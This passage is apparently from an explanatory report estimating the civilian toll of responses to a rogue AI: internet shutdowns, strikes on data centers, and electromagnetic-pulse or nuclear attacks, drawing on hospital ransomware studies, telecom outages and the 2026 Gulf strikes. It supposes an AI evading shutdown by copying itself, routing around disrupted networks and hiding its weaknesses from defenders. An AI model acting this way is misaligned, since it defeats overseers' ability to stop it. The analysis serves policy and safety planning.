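| Freight and food | Orders, delivery routes, customs papers | Repeat the last order, use paper documents | Days for fresh food, longer for dry goods |
| Control of power and water | Remote readings and switching | Send staff to run each site by hand | Days to weeks, depending on staff |

These limits are informed guesses, because no country has had to use all of these fallbacks at once. Hospitals have had the most practice. After a cyberattack forces them onto backup procedures, they rely on those procedures for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms, 2019) covers three Swedish emergency departments that worked without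 their electronic patient records for 96 hours, half of which was an unexpected breakdown.

Utilities can sometimes run their equipment by hand too. In 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and restored power within hours. A utility that has replaced most of its field staff with remote controls would take longer.

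A network failure can also stop deliveries even when the physical equipment still works. In 2021, ransomware (malicious software that locks computers until the owner pays) hit the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution, and filling stations across the Southeast ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill up.

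The fallbacks would probably fail sooner in a general shutdown because they depend on each other. A pharmacist can write an order on paper, but someone has to carry it to a warehouse, and the driver who brings the medicines back has to pay for fuel. Some fallbacks also use the internet. When a cyberattack in South Africa disabled hospital communications, clinicians turned to Gmail and social media (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*).

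### Emergency calls that never connected

Shortly after midnight on September 18, 2025, the Australian phone company Optus began a routine network upgrade that cut off calls to Triple Zero, the country's emergency number. The outage lasted almost 14 hours and affected two states, as well as the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. James's *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage* reports that 455 of 605 emergency calls failed to connect.

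Ordinary calls went through by another route while emergency calls failed, RNZ reported, which made the problem easier to miss. Optus first told the government that up to 10 calls were affected, according to *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* by Chisholm, the official responsible for communications. A phone that loses its own network should "camp on" to a competitor's to make an emergency call, but many phones failed to do so that day. An independent review identified this as a deeper, unresolved problem, according to TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society.

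Sources disagree about how many deaths to link to the Optus Triple Zero outage. The number was initially four, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. Chisholm told senators it was three, and James gives two in his account of the review that Optus commissioned and released that December.

Two to four deaths among 455 failed calls is one death for every 110 to 230 calls. Applying that ratio to a whole country would be a mistake. Some of the deaths might have happened even if an ambulance had come, so the ratio may be too high. On the other hand, callers in Australia could borrow a phone that used another network, which would be impossible in a general shutdown.

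Canada had a larger outage on July 8, 2022, when the phone and internet company Rogers lost its national network for about a day. More than 12 million customers lost service, and debit card payments stopped across the country because the payment network relied on Rogers. Many emergency calls also failed. Rogers's towers kept transmitting even though they couldn't connect calls, so many phones stayed attached to them instead of switching to a competitor's network. No published study estimates how many people died because of the outage.

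### Hospitals without their computers

The strongest evidence on deaths comes from ransomware attacks on American hospitals. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces* identified 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. It linked them to records from Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers people over 65.

McGlave and colleagues compared patients who were already in the hospital when an attack began with patients who had gone home during the previous five weeks. Patients who are still in the hospital tend to be sicker than those who have left, so more of them would die even without an attack. This is also true at hospitals that weren't attacked, so the researchers measured how much larger the gap in death rates was at attacked hospitals than at other hospitals in the same state. They left out nearby hospitals, which might have been taking in extra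 patients because of the attack.

In their working paper, an attack raised the share of these patients who died in the hospital by 0.77 percentage points, a relative increase of 21%, though the result was only marginally significant (P = 0.07). When they compared against hospitals that were attacked later, the increase was 1.2 points, or 36%. The version that Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay published in 2026 reports an increase of 34% to 38%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

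The working paper found larger increases in some groups. In the 31 attacks that forced hospitals to turn away ambulances or delay scheduled care, deaths rose by 36% to 55%. Among Black patients, they rose by 62% to 73%. McGlave and colleagues note that earlier research also found Black patients suffering more when hospitals were under strain.

They found no increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. The attacks may have hastened some deaths by only a few weeks, or the effect may have been too small to detect over the longer period.

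An attacked hospital treated 17% to 25% fewer patients in the first week and had 26% fewer ambulance arrivals. Emergency visits across the surrounding area didn't fall, because neighboring hospitals took in nearly all the displaced patients. McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths at those neighboring hospitals. If every hospital lost its network at once, patients couldn't be diverted to one with a working network.

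Taking in those patients may also have done harm that the study couldn't measure. Straw and colleagues review research in which hospitals near an attacked one had longer waits, more ambulance arrivals and more patients leaving on their own initiative. In one study they cite, the share of people who survived a cardiac arrest outside the hospital with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. A single survivor among 22 patients would give a rate of 4.5%, so chance could explain a good part of the drop.

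Over the six years, ransomware killed an estimated 69 to 76 Medicare patients, according to Straw and colleagues, who take the figure from the published study. If that study covers about the same 163 hospitals, this is a little under half a death per hospital. The United States has roughly 5,000 general hospitals. If all of them lost their computers at the same time and the rate stayed the same, the toll would be:

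5,000 × (69 to 76) ÷ 163 ≈ 2,100 to 2,300 deaths

This estimate extrapolates from real attacks and could be too low or too high. It leaves out patients who aren't on Medicare and assumes that other hospitals can still help, so the true toll could be higher. But ransomware locks the computers inside a hospital, while an internet shutdown would cut their connections to the outside. A hospital that keeps its records on its own machines could still read them, but one that keeps them in a distant data center would be in much the same position as a hospital under attack.

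Straw and colleagues collected 316 descriptions of harm to patients during cyberattacks, from 59 published studies and from posts on Reddit. Those at high risk included patients who need urgent treatment, such as people having a stroke, and patients who rely on digital systems and can deteriorate quickly, such as people with diabetes or cancer. Clinicians had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. Nurses gave patients bells and whistles to call for help because the call buttons had stopped working, and staff described patients dying while nobody could reach the right doctor. The Reddit posts are unverified, so they are more useful for learning what can go wrong than for counting deaths.

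Laboratories are another weak point, because one laboratory can serve many hospitals. A 2024 cyberattack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals in London, led to canceled transfusions and operations. Reports attributed 170 incidents of patient harm to the attack, including one confirmed death.

Evidence from England conflicts with this. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected 34 hospital trusts, which run public hospitals and some other health services. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared the infected trusts with the others and found 6% fewer admissions but no difference in deaths in emergency departments.

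That result is less reassuring than it looks. An average trust has about 0.3 emergency-department deaths a day, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.1 fewer to 0.1 more, so the result is consistent with an increase of around a third. Ghafur and colleagues also didn't count deaths on the wards, where most of the patients in the American study would have been. A researcher stopped WannaCry from spreading on the day it began, so other hospitals could take the patients. Ghafur and colleagues say nobody knows what would have happened in a larger attack.

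On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning hospital networks from the outside to detect ransomware. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports that they saw disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, about a third. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 directly concerned patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring fetuses.

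About 58% of hospital services recovered within six hours, but 8% were out for more than two days. The fix wouldn't install over the internet, so someone had to work on each affected computer by hand. Tully and colleagues measured outages, not deaths, so their study doesn't establish whether anyone died. It does show that one fault can disable a large share of a country's hospitals at once, so the nearest alternative hospital may be down too.

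### National shutdowns and the violence that comes with them

Governments have cut whole countries off from the internet, though not to stop an AI. The Taliban shut down the internet and most phone service across Afghanistan for about two days from September 29, 2025. Flights stopped, banks couldn't operate normally, and aid agencies lost contact with their staff a month after an earthquake killed more than 2,000 people in the east. Nobody has published an estimate of the deaths caused by the shutdown.

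Such an estimate would be hard to make because the aid workers and clinics that would report deaths had also lost their connections. It also wouldn't apply easily to a richer country. Afghans buy most things with cash, and many clinics there keep paper records, so two days offline would probably disrupt their lives less than it would in Canada or Sweden. But poor countries also have fewer ambulances and smaller stocks of medicine to rely on once supplies stop.

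Iran cut its internet connections on January 8, 2026, during mass protests, and kept severe restrictions for weeks. Security forces killed thousands of people. The government later put the death toll at about 3,100, and human rights groups gave much higher figures.

The protesters died from gunfire and other violence, so their deaths don't belong in an estimate of what a defensive response would do. The shutdown may have helped the killers by making it harder for people to warn each other and send out evidence. Some deaths would be hard to assign to either the violence or the shutdown, such as that of a wounded person whose family couldn't phone for an ambulance. Other deaths would have had nothing to do with the protests, such as one from a heart attack in a town with no phone service. No published count separates these deaths from the rest.

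Iran has spent years building a domestic network that can run banks and government services while foreign connections are down. Cutting a country off from the rest of the world is therefore much less dangerous than cutting the connections inside it. But isolating a country would do little against an AI that already had copies on both sides of the border.

### Would a shutdown stop the AI?

Vermeer examines whether the United States could shut down the global internet on its own and at short notice. He considers both interfering with the systems that direct traffic and physically disconnecting the major links. He bases his analysis on how the internet is built, since nobody has tried this.

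He thinks a complete shutdown is probably infeasible. The internet has few, if any, central points whose failure would bring down the rest, because its designers meant it to keep working when parts broke. Thousands of organizations in many countries control it, and many of them wouldn't take orders from the US government. Some would notice the disruption and undo it, sometimes automatically. Physically disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of almost every country. Even then, some traffic could move over satellites and private cables.

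A partial shutdown is more realistic, because a small number of sites handle a large share of the world's traffic. It would slow an AI down by leaving it with fewer and weaker connections. For example, copying a one-terabyte model file takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a fast connection between data centers, but about nine days at 10 megabits per second, which is closer to a poor home connection. The short messages that copies of an AI would need to coordinate would still get through either connection almost at once.

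Vermeer also points out that some of the systems a government could disrupt exist for human convenience. People depend on them to find a website or reach a service, but a capable AI might find a way around the damage, so the same disruption could hurt people more than the AI. A pharmacy has to reach one particular company's computers to fill an order, and its staff can't redesign the network when that connection fails. An AI that only needs to stay in touch with its copies could use any connection that still works.

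Even a perfect shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove its copies, and Vermeer notes that they would have to coordinate this without the internet. Teams in different countries would need to agree on which machines to check, share a method for detecting the AI and report what they found, all by radio, courier or separate networks set up beforehand. Security companies normally send out detection tools and warnings online.

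A government that tried to cut the internet could cause most of the harm of a shutdown and get little of the benefit. Hospitals and shops could lose the connections they rely on within hours, while the AI kept enough of its own to keep operating. The harm would last as long as the search for copies of the AI, which the shutdown itself would slow.

There is still a case for a partial shutdown. If an AI was spreading quickly, nine days of delay for each new copy could give defenders time to isolate the machines it already had, which might save far more people than the shutdown killed. To use that time, defenders would need working communications and a way to recognize the AI. Vermeer concludes that unilateral action on short notice is risky and would probably not be enough. He thinks countries that had planned together could respond locally or regionally, with less collateral damage.

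### What would an estimate need?

A simple estimate of deaths would multiply three numbers for each service that depends on the internet: how many people urgently need it each day, what share of them can't get it or a substitute, and how much that raises their chance of dying. Multiplying the result by the number of days the shutdown lasts gives the total for that service, if the daily risk stays constant. The risk would probably rise, because paper records get harder to manage as they pile up and pharmacies run out of stock.

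Researchers know fairly well how many people need urgent help in rich countries, which record heart attacks and ambulance calls. The share who can't get help is much harder to estimate, because it depends on which private networks survive and which hospitals can run their software locally. Companies often don't know what their systems depend on until a supplier fails, as many Canadian shops discovered when Rogers's network went down. The ransomware studies estimate the added risk of death, but only for one kind of service in one country.

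Adding up the deaths from losing each service separately would also give the wrong answer. A patient who can't call an ambulance and then reaches a hospital without records faces two dangers at once, and each may make the other worse. The nursing homes in Texas that lost both power and water suggest how large this combined effect can be. A good estimate would need data from places where several services failed together, and would have to allow for people adapting, such as by posting ambulances at street corners or having neighbors check on each other.

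Some of that data may already exist. Canada keeps good death records, and Rogers had more customers in some areas than in others, so a researcher could check whether deaths rose more where more people lost service. A one-day outage might cause too few deaths to detect, but even a rough upper limit on the number of deaths would be better than what is available now.

Deaths from a long shutdown would be much harder to estimate than deaths from a short one. In the first days, the people at risk would mostly be those who were already ill. After several weeks without electronic payments or freight systems, healthy people could go hungry even though farms and warehouses still had food. No modern economy has gone through that, so there are no figures for the services whose loss might cause the most deaths.

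## What would attacks on data centers do to civilians?

A missile that hit a data center would probably kill few people inside it. More could die because they relied on services that ran there, and far more could die if the attack started a war. No state has bombed a data center to stop an AI. The closest evidence comes from Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in the Gulf in 2026, and nobody has published a count of the people those attacks hurt.

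### Who has proposed such attacks

The best-known proposal is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* (2023), a TIME magazine article. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking) to wipe out humanity if companies build it with anything like current methods. He wanted an international ban on large training runs, a limit on computing power that would fall over time, and a record of every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought governments should fear a breach of the ban more than a war between nations.

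In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict such attacks more than they recommend them. They expect rivals to sabotage any country that seems close to dominating the world through AI, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The rivals could start with espionage and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks on power plants or data center cooling systems, and end with physical strikes on the data centers. The paper calls physical strikes "likely unnecessary", but in case they happen, it recommends building large AI data centers far from cities and holding inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer AI services.

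MIRI's governance team has since drafted a treaty with its own rules for using force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would let a member state act on credible evidence that anyone, member or not, was building superintelligence or about to start. The state could use cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy AI hardware by military force. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to announce what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and the treaty's governing council would review the attack.

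The draft tells states to minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". In practice, the attacker would decide how much harm the mission required, at least until the review. None of these three works estimates how many people an attack would kill.

### Preventing an AI or fighting one

All three proposals mainly aim to stop a dangerous AI before anyone finishes building it, which is the easier case. Training an advanced AI takes thousands of chips in a building that is hard to hide, so an attacker can know where to aim, and destroying the building delays the project. There may be weeks or months for diplomacy and for warning the workers. A secret cluster built to break a treaty probably wouldn't host hospital records, but a commercial site might, since some AI companies rent computing power from cloud providers that also serve banks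 and governments.

If an AI attempting a takeover is already running and has copied itself to other sites, bombing one site removes only the copies there. Vermeer left strikes on power and computing infrastructure out of his comparison of global options because, after what he calls a cursory look, he concluded that they would be difficult to scale to the whole world.

A government that tried anyway would have to bomb ordinary cloud data centers in many countries. Some of those buildings also carry much of the internet. Vermeer cites an estimate that 50 to 70% of internet traffic passed through the data centers of Loudoun County, Virginia, in 2016. The estimate is old and hard to check, but destroying even part of that cluster would cut off internet access for people who had never stored anything there. A campaign against a more widely spread AI would harm more civilians and be less likely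 to work.

### What happened in the Gulf

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states. On March 1, drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Another drone came down near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Reuters called the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a data center run by a major US technology company, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

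The drone strikes on Amazon's data centers damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the firefighting caused more damage, according to Chan's *Iran's revenge* (2026). Cyber Security News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted* (2026) reported that the outage degraded or knocked out more than 109 AWS services. Customers of several large UAE banks lost access to their mobile apps or phone banking, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain disrupting services* (2026). TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* also lists payment platforms and Careem, an app that people in the UAE use to order rides and food, among the affected services.

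Many of these services came back within days by moving to AWS sites in Europe, Asia or the United States. EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet whose own website had gone down, reported that Careem and several payment and trading apps were working again, but Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and contact center were still offline. Some customers couldn't move as easily because the law required them to keep their data in the country.

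AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones, which are groups of data centers built some distance apart so that one fire or flood won't disable them all. The separation worked at first, and Chan described the early March disruption as localized and limited. But drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month, and an Iranian strike reportedly hit it in early April. According to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), the whole region became unavailable after a second zone failed in April.

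In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Iranian state media claimed the missiles destroyed it.

In September, AWS said it couldn't restore access to the Bahrain region or to one of its three UAE zones. Some customers have lost data permanently, as Markovic reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS has given no date for restoring service in either country, and UAE officials have raised the idea of putting data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

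Much less is known about the people affected. AWS didn't disclose whether the March strikes had injured any staff, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026). Bahrain's interior ministry gave no casualty figures after the April attack, according to Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*. Nobody has published a study of whether anyone died because a service failed. The services named in press reports are mostly banks, payment companies and delivery apps, and a few days without those would rarely kill anyone.

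An attack on an AI could be worse for customers than the failure of AWS's Bahrain region. Most customers there had moved their software out before the region failed, because AWS started telling them to leave in March. Defenders fighting an AI might not risk giving that warning, since the AI could read it too, and customers might carry copies of the AI out with their software. Defenders would also want to hit every zone the AI was using, including the ones that held everyone's backups.

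### Who would die

The number of people at the site usually limits the direct deaths. A large data center usually has dozens of people on duty, or perhaps a couple of hundred, and there might be fewer at night. But a big AI campus under construction can have several thousand workers, and an attacker who wanted to stop a project early might strike then. Some data centers are also in the middle of cities, where a missile that missed could hit an apartment building.

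The number of people who depend on services hosted at the site has no such limit. Suppose, as an invented example, that a data center holds the records of 200 hospitals and there is no usable copy elsewhere. At the rate estimated for ransomware attacks, 69 to 76 Medicare patients for about 163 hospitals, the toll would be:

200 × (69 to 76) ÷ 163 ≈ 85 to 93 deaths

That is more people than a typical night shift, and it counts only people on Medicare. But if the hospitals had good backups in another region, the number could be close to zero, and direct deaths would be the larger group. Direct deaths are likely to be the smallest category when the site supports a service that people need to stay alive and that nobody can quickly move elsewhere.

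Attacks on power plants could be far deadlier. During the 1991 Gulf War, bombing destroyed most of Iraq's generating capacity, and water and sewage treatment failed as a result. Ascherio and colleagues estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1992 that about 46,900 more Iraqi children than expected died between January and August 1991. That figure also includes deaths from uprisings and economic sanctions. Destroying one plant that feeds a data center would do much less harm than disabling a whole country's grid.

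Attacks on data centers could kill the most people by starting a war. The Gulf attacks don't show how likely that is, because Iran was already at war when it hit the data centers. Attacks on nuclear facilities are a better comparison, and their outcomes have varied. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, and a Syrian reactor in 2007. Neither raid led to a war. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and the United States joined in nine days later, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for their own enforcement terms. That war killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel, by the two governments' counts, and most of them weren't at nuclear sites. But Israel also attacked commanders and missile bases from the first day, so the war didn't grow out of a raid on nuclear sites alone.

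Scher and colleagues try to reduce this danger by having members of their proposed treaty promise not to retaliate against a properly conducted attack. But countries that never signed would be among the most likely targets, and they would not have made that promise. If one of them retaliated with nuclear weapons, the deaths could exceed those from everything else in this comparison.

### What the law of armed conflict allows

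The law of armed conflict sets the rules for how states may fight. Its main written source on attacks is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have never ratified it, but most governments treat its central rules as binding on everyone.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives. A building counts as one if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The law has no special category for buildings that soldiers and civilians share, so a data center that runs an army's targeting software can be a lawful target even if a thousand shops also use it.

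Iran used this kind of reasoning when its Revolutionary Guards claimed that the data centers supported "the enemy's" military and intelligence activities, according to Republic World's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes*. The US military does use AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but the military hasn't disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations. Its use of AWS doesn't show that it used the buildings Iran hit. Outsiders can't judge whether these were lawful targets without knowing what ran inside them.

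Harm to the shops is judged under the rule of proportionality. An attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The test depends on what the attacker could know beforehand, so a lawful attack can still turn out very badly.

The attacker must also take precautions, such as verifying the target, choosing the weapon and time of attack that endanger the fewest people, and warning civilians where circumstances permit. The side being attacked also has a duty to keep military objectives away from populated areas as far as it can, which fits the advice from Hendrycks and colleagues to put large AI data centers in remote places.

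Lawyers disagree about whether losing a service counts as civilian harm. The Protocol's list covers death, injury and damage to civilian objects. If a patient dies because a hospital lost its records, that is a civilian death, but lawyers disagree about how indirect a harm can be before an attacker no longer has to consider it. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* would count people who die very soon after an attack on a power plant because a connected hospital lost electricity. Under the manual, commanders need not count more remote harms or temporary disruptions of civilian life. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count any indirect harm that an attacker could reasonably foresee.

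On the American reading, a few days without a banking app wouldn't count, but a payment failure that left people unable to buy food for weeks would be much harder to dismiss. Whether lost data counts is also disputed. The majority view in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, is that data is not an "object", so deleting it would not by itself count as damage. The Red Cross disagrees. If the majority is right, an attacker could leave the permanent loss of a bank's records out of the calculation unless it led to some other harm.

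### When the enemy is an AI

These rules apply to armed conflicts, which are fights between states or involving organized armed groups. An AI is not a state, and it's unclear whether software alone, with no people involved, could count as an armed group. A government that destroyed a data center on its own territory might therefore not be in an armed conflict. In that case, its ordinary law and human rights obligations would apply, and these usually allow officials to use lethal force only where it is strictly necessary to protect life. Killing workers at the data center would be very hard to defend if there had been time to evacuate them.

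A strike abroad also uses force against the country where the data center stands, and that country may have done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognizes a right of self-defense. They argue that AI might develop so quickly that states would have to act first. But Article 51 refers to self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have argued for decades about whether it allows force before one. The case for self-defense is much weaker against a chip cluster that might produce a dangerous AI next year than against an AI already attacking power stations.

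Proportionality would also be hard to apply. If a thousand copies of an AI are running, destroying one may bring almost no military advantage, and then even a few expected deaths could be excessive. A government could instead count the whole campaign as one attack that would save humanity, in which case hardly any number of deaths would look excessive. The law doesn't settle which comparison to make for an enemy with many copies, so commanders would probably choose the one that permits what they already want to do.

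### Cutting the power to one site instead

Vermeer thinks that defenders who know their targets and don't need a worldwide effect would probably do better to cut the power to a cluster of data centers, or to a region, than to use a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP). He doesn't compare power cuts with bombing, but cutting the power to a single site also has clear advantages over a missile strike. The staff can walk out, and the servers survive, so customers can get their data back once someone has established that it's safe to switch the site on again.

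When the drone strike in the UAE started a fire, firefighters shut off both the power to the site and its generators. Authorities who can send people to a site can therefore shut off its backup power too, provided that nobody there resists. Cutting power to a site in another country would be harder, because they would need the host government's help or would have to attack its grid.

Cutting off a data center's power would deprive people of the services hosted there, just as a strike would, at least until those services moved elsewhere. The neighbors would keep their electricity if the site had its own connection to the grid, but otherwise the same switch might cut off homes and clinics. Disconnecting a very large data center also leaves the grid with more power than it needs. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line caused about 60 data centers in Northern Virginia to switch to their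 own generators at once, which suddenly removed roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand. Operators had to adjust the grid to keep it stable, but no blackout followed. A government that planned to disconnect many sites should warn the grid operator. If it cut the power to a whole region, as Vermeer also suggests, it would cause the same kinds of deaths as any other blackout.

The main argument for bombing a data center is that the effect might be permanent. After a power cut, the AI's files are still on the drives, and anyone who restores the power could start it again. A strike may destroy the drives, though some may still work even if the building is damaged. Defenders who controlled the site could cut the power and remove the drives, which would make a strike unnecessary.

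Scher and colleagues also mention that the United States and China could agree to install kill switches in their chip clusters, though their draft doesn't require it. Either country could then permanently disable the other's clusters without anyone entering the building. This could spare the workers and perhaps prevent a war, but the switches would have to be in place before the crisis, and they wouldn't stop an AI that had already copied itself onto other machines.

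## What would nuclear weapons and electromagnetic pulses do?

Nuclear weapons could make a defensive response deadlier than any other measure could, mostly because using them could start a nuclear war. A government might explode them high above the ground to disable electronics, or on or near sites that an AI controls. Nobody has done either to stop an AI, so the evidence comes from Cold War tests, the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and models of fires, climate and harvests.

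### How the pulse damages electronics and power lines

A nuclear explosion at high altitude sends out gamma rays, which knock electrons loose from the air below. The Earth's magnetic field bends their paths, which makes them give off a burst of energy like a very strong radio signal. This process is the main source of a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP).

The fast part of the pulse is over in about a millionth of a second and creates high voltages in anything that conducts electricity. Vermeer uses a standard peak strength of 50,000 volts per meter, which would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimeter long:

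50,000 volts per meter × 0.01 meters = 500 volts

An electromagnetic pulse could permanently damage small components connected to an antenna. Longer wires collect more energy, so a computer plugged into a long cable is in more danger than a phone lying on a table.

A slower part of the pulse lasts for minutes and drives currents through long transmission lines. These currents can overheat the large transformers that connect the lines, and utilities may need years to replace them.

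Nuclear tests in 1962 offer a little evidence. In July, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometers above the Pacific. Some streetlights went out in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away, and burglar alarms went off, but the islands kept their power. Soviet tests over Kazakhstan later that year damaged long telephone and power lines. Electronics have changed so much since then that these tests are a poor guide to what would happen to a modern data center.

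### How many explosions would it take?

Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse, meaning more than 75% of the peak, over roughly 100,000 square kilometers. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometers, so blanketing it would take about:

8,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 80 explosions

Vermeer gives a range of 50 to 100. He also works out an extreme example in which defenders need to cover a tenth of the world's land:

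150,000,000 × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

He worked out these rough figures from a chart in a 2010 technical study. Defenders would need far fewer explosions to hit only a few known sites, and more to cover more land.

A weaker pulse would reach much further, over more than a million square kilometers per explosion. Most of that area would get less than half the peak strength, which might not damage many computers. But long power lines might still pick up enough energy to cause power outages well outside the area where the pulse could disable an AI's hardware.

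Defenders couldn't set off all the explosions at once, because each one leaves the air below it electrically charged, which weakens the next pulse until the air recovers. Vermeer says the necessary delay is unknown. The AI and every government watching the explosions would have that time to react.

### Why people might lose more than the AI

Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, according to guidelines that Vermeer cites. The one-centimeter antenna would then pick up about 50 volts instead of 500. Brick and concrete give less protection, but still a significant amount. Surge protectors also help, as do the defenses against static electricity built into many modern devices. Vermeer thinks the materials and designs used for large computing facilities may protect them especially well.

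The grid is more exposed because most of its lines run outdoors for hundreds of kilometers. A HEMP attack could therefore black out a city while leaving the computers in its data centers intact. The data centers would lose grid power too, but many have backup generators, which most homes lack. Defenders counting on the blackout to stop the AI would have to wait for the generators to run out of fuel.

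The explosions would be too high to burn or crush anyone on the ground. Almost all the deaths would come from lost services, as in any long blackout, but burned-out transformers would make the blackout harder to end than a deliberate shutdown. The pulse might also damage the water pumps, radios and hospital equipment that people would rely on until power returned.

Nobody has a sound estimate of how many people would die, and the 90% claim about Americans is too rough to be one. Pulses covering a tenth of the world's land could affect far more than a tenth of its people, since data centers tend to be in the same regions as their users.

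### Vermeer's four assumptions

Vermeer thinks a HEMP attack would be a viable defense only if four assumptions all held.

- **The pulse does enough damage.** Shielding, the position of each device and its internal design all affect the result. Vermeer thinks the effects are probably unknowable without setting off a real HEMP.
- **Enough suitable weapons are available.** A country needs warheads of the right design and missiles that can carry them to the right places. Vermeer assumes that the United States has or could get enough for a small set of targets, but a global effect would probably take hundreds of explosions.
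- **The attack hurts the AI more than it hurts humanity.** People would be destroying the power, computers and communications they might need to keep fighting. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, it might recover first.
- **Other nuclear powers don't respond with a massive attack.** Otherwise, defenders would have replaced one threat to their country's existence with another.

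Vermeer says it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially if the effect had to be global. He told Vox that people put forward "wild options" like this one as if they were viable.

The third assumption may be hardest to satisfy when a government is desperate enough to try a HEMP attack. Vermeer would consider one only against an AI that threatened the government or humanity as a whole, and he supposes that such an AI might survive without people to maintain it. If the AI still needed human power plants and repair crews, the collapse of society would harm it badly, but it would also be easier to stop in other ways. An AI with its own robots and power supply would be more dangerous, and a ruined grid would harm it less.

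A HEMP attack might still be justified if the AI was about to kill nearly everyone and its hardware was fragile, because even a terrible blackout might then save lives. But defenders would have to know beforehand that the hardware was fragile, and an AI that expected the attack would have strong reason to hide this.

### Nuclear strikes on sites an AI controls

A conventional missile can destroy an ordinary data center. A nuclear weapon would be more useful if the site was deep underground, or if defenders knew which district the AI was using but not which buildings. In the second case, they would destroy the whole district and kill everyone who lived there.

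The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a scientific review that the US Congress ordered, describes how a nuclear explosion causes damage. The explosion's heat can burn people and start fires kilometers away, unless something opaque blocks it. The blast wave then knocks down buildings. It may blow out some fires, but it also starts new ones and leaves smoldering rubble that can set off larger fires. The explosion also gives off dangerous radiation.

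An explosion on or near the ground also lifts soil and pieces of buildings into its cloud. This material becomes highly radioactive, and much of it falls within 24 hours, mostly downwind. As the National Academies note, explosions at the heights that spread blast damage most widely generally produce the least fallout. A strike on an ordinary building might therefore cause little fallout, but a bomb used against a bunker would probably have to explode at ground level, and its fallout could endanger people in towns far away. In 1954, fallout from a very large American test in the Pacific caused radiation sickness in the crew of a Japanese fishing boat about 130 kilometers away, and one of them died that year.

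Fallout is most dangerous at first. As a rule of thumb, the radiation falls to a tenth of its strength for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two days it is about a hundredth as strong as it was after one hour. People who stay in a basement or the middle of a large building for those two days can avoid most of the exposure. But they need water and a warning that fallout is coming, and both would be hard to get if the same defensive response had cut off power and networks.

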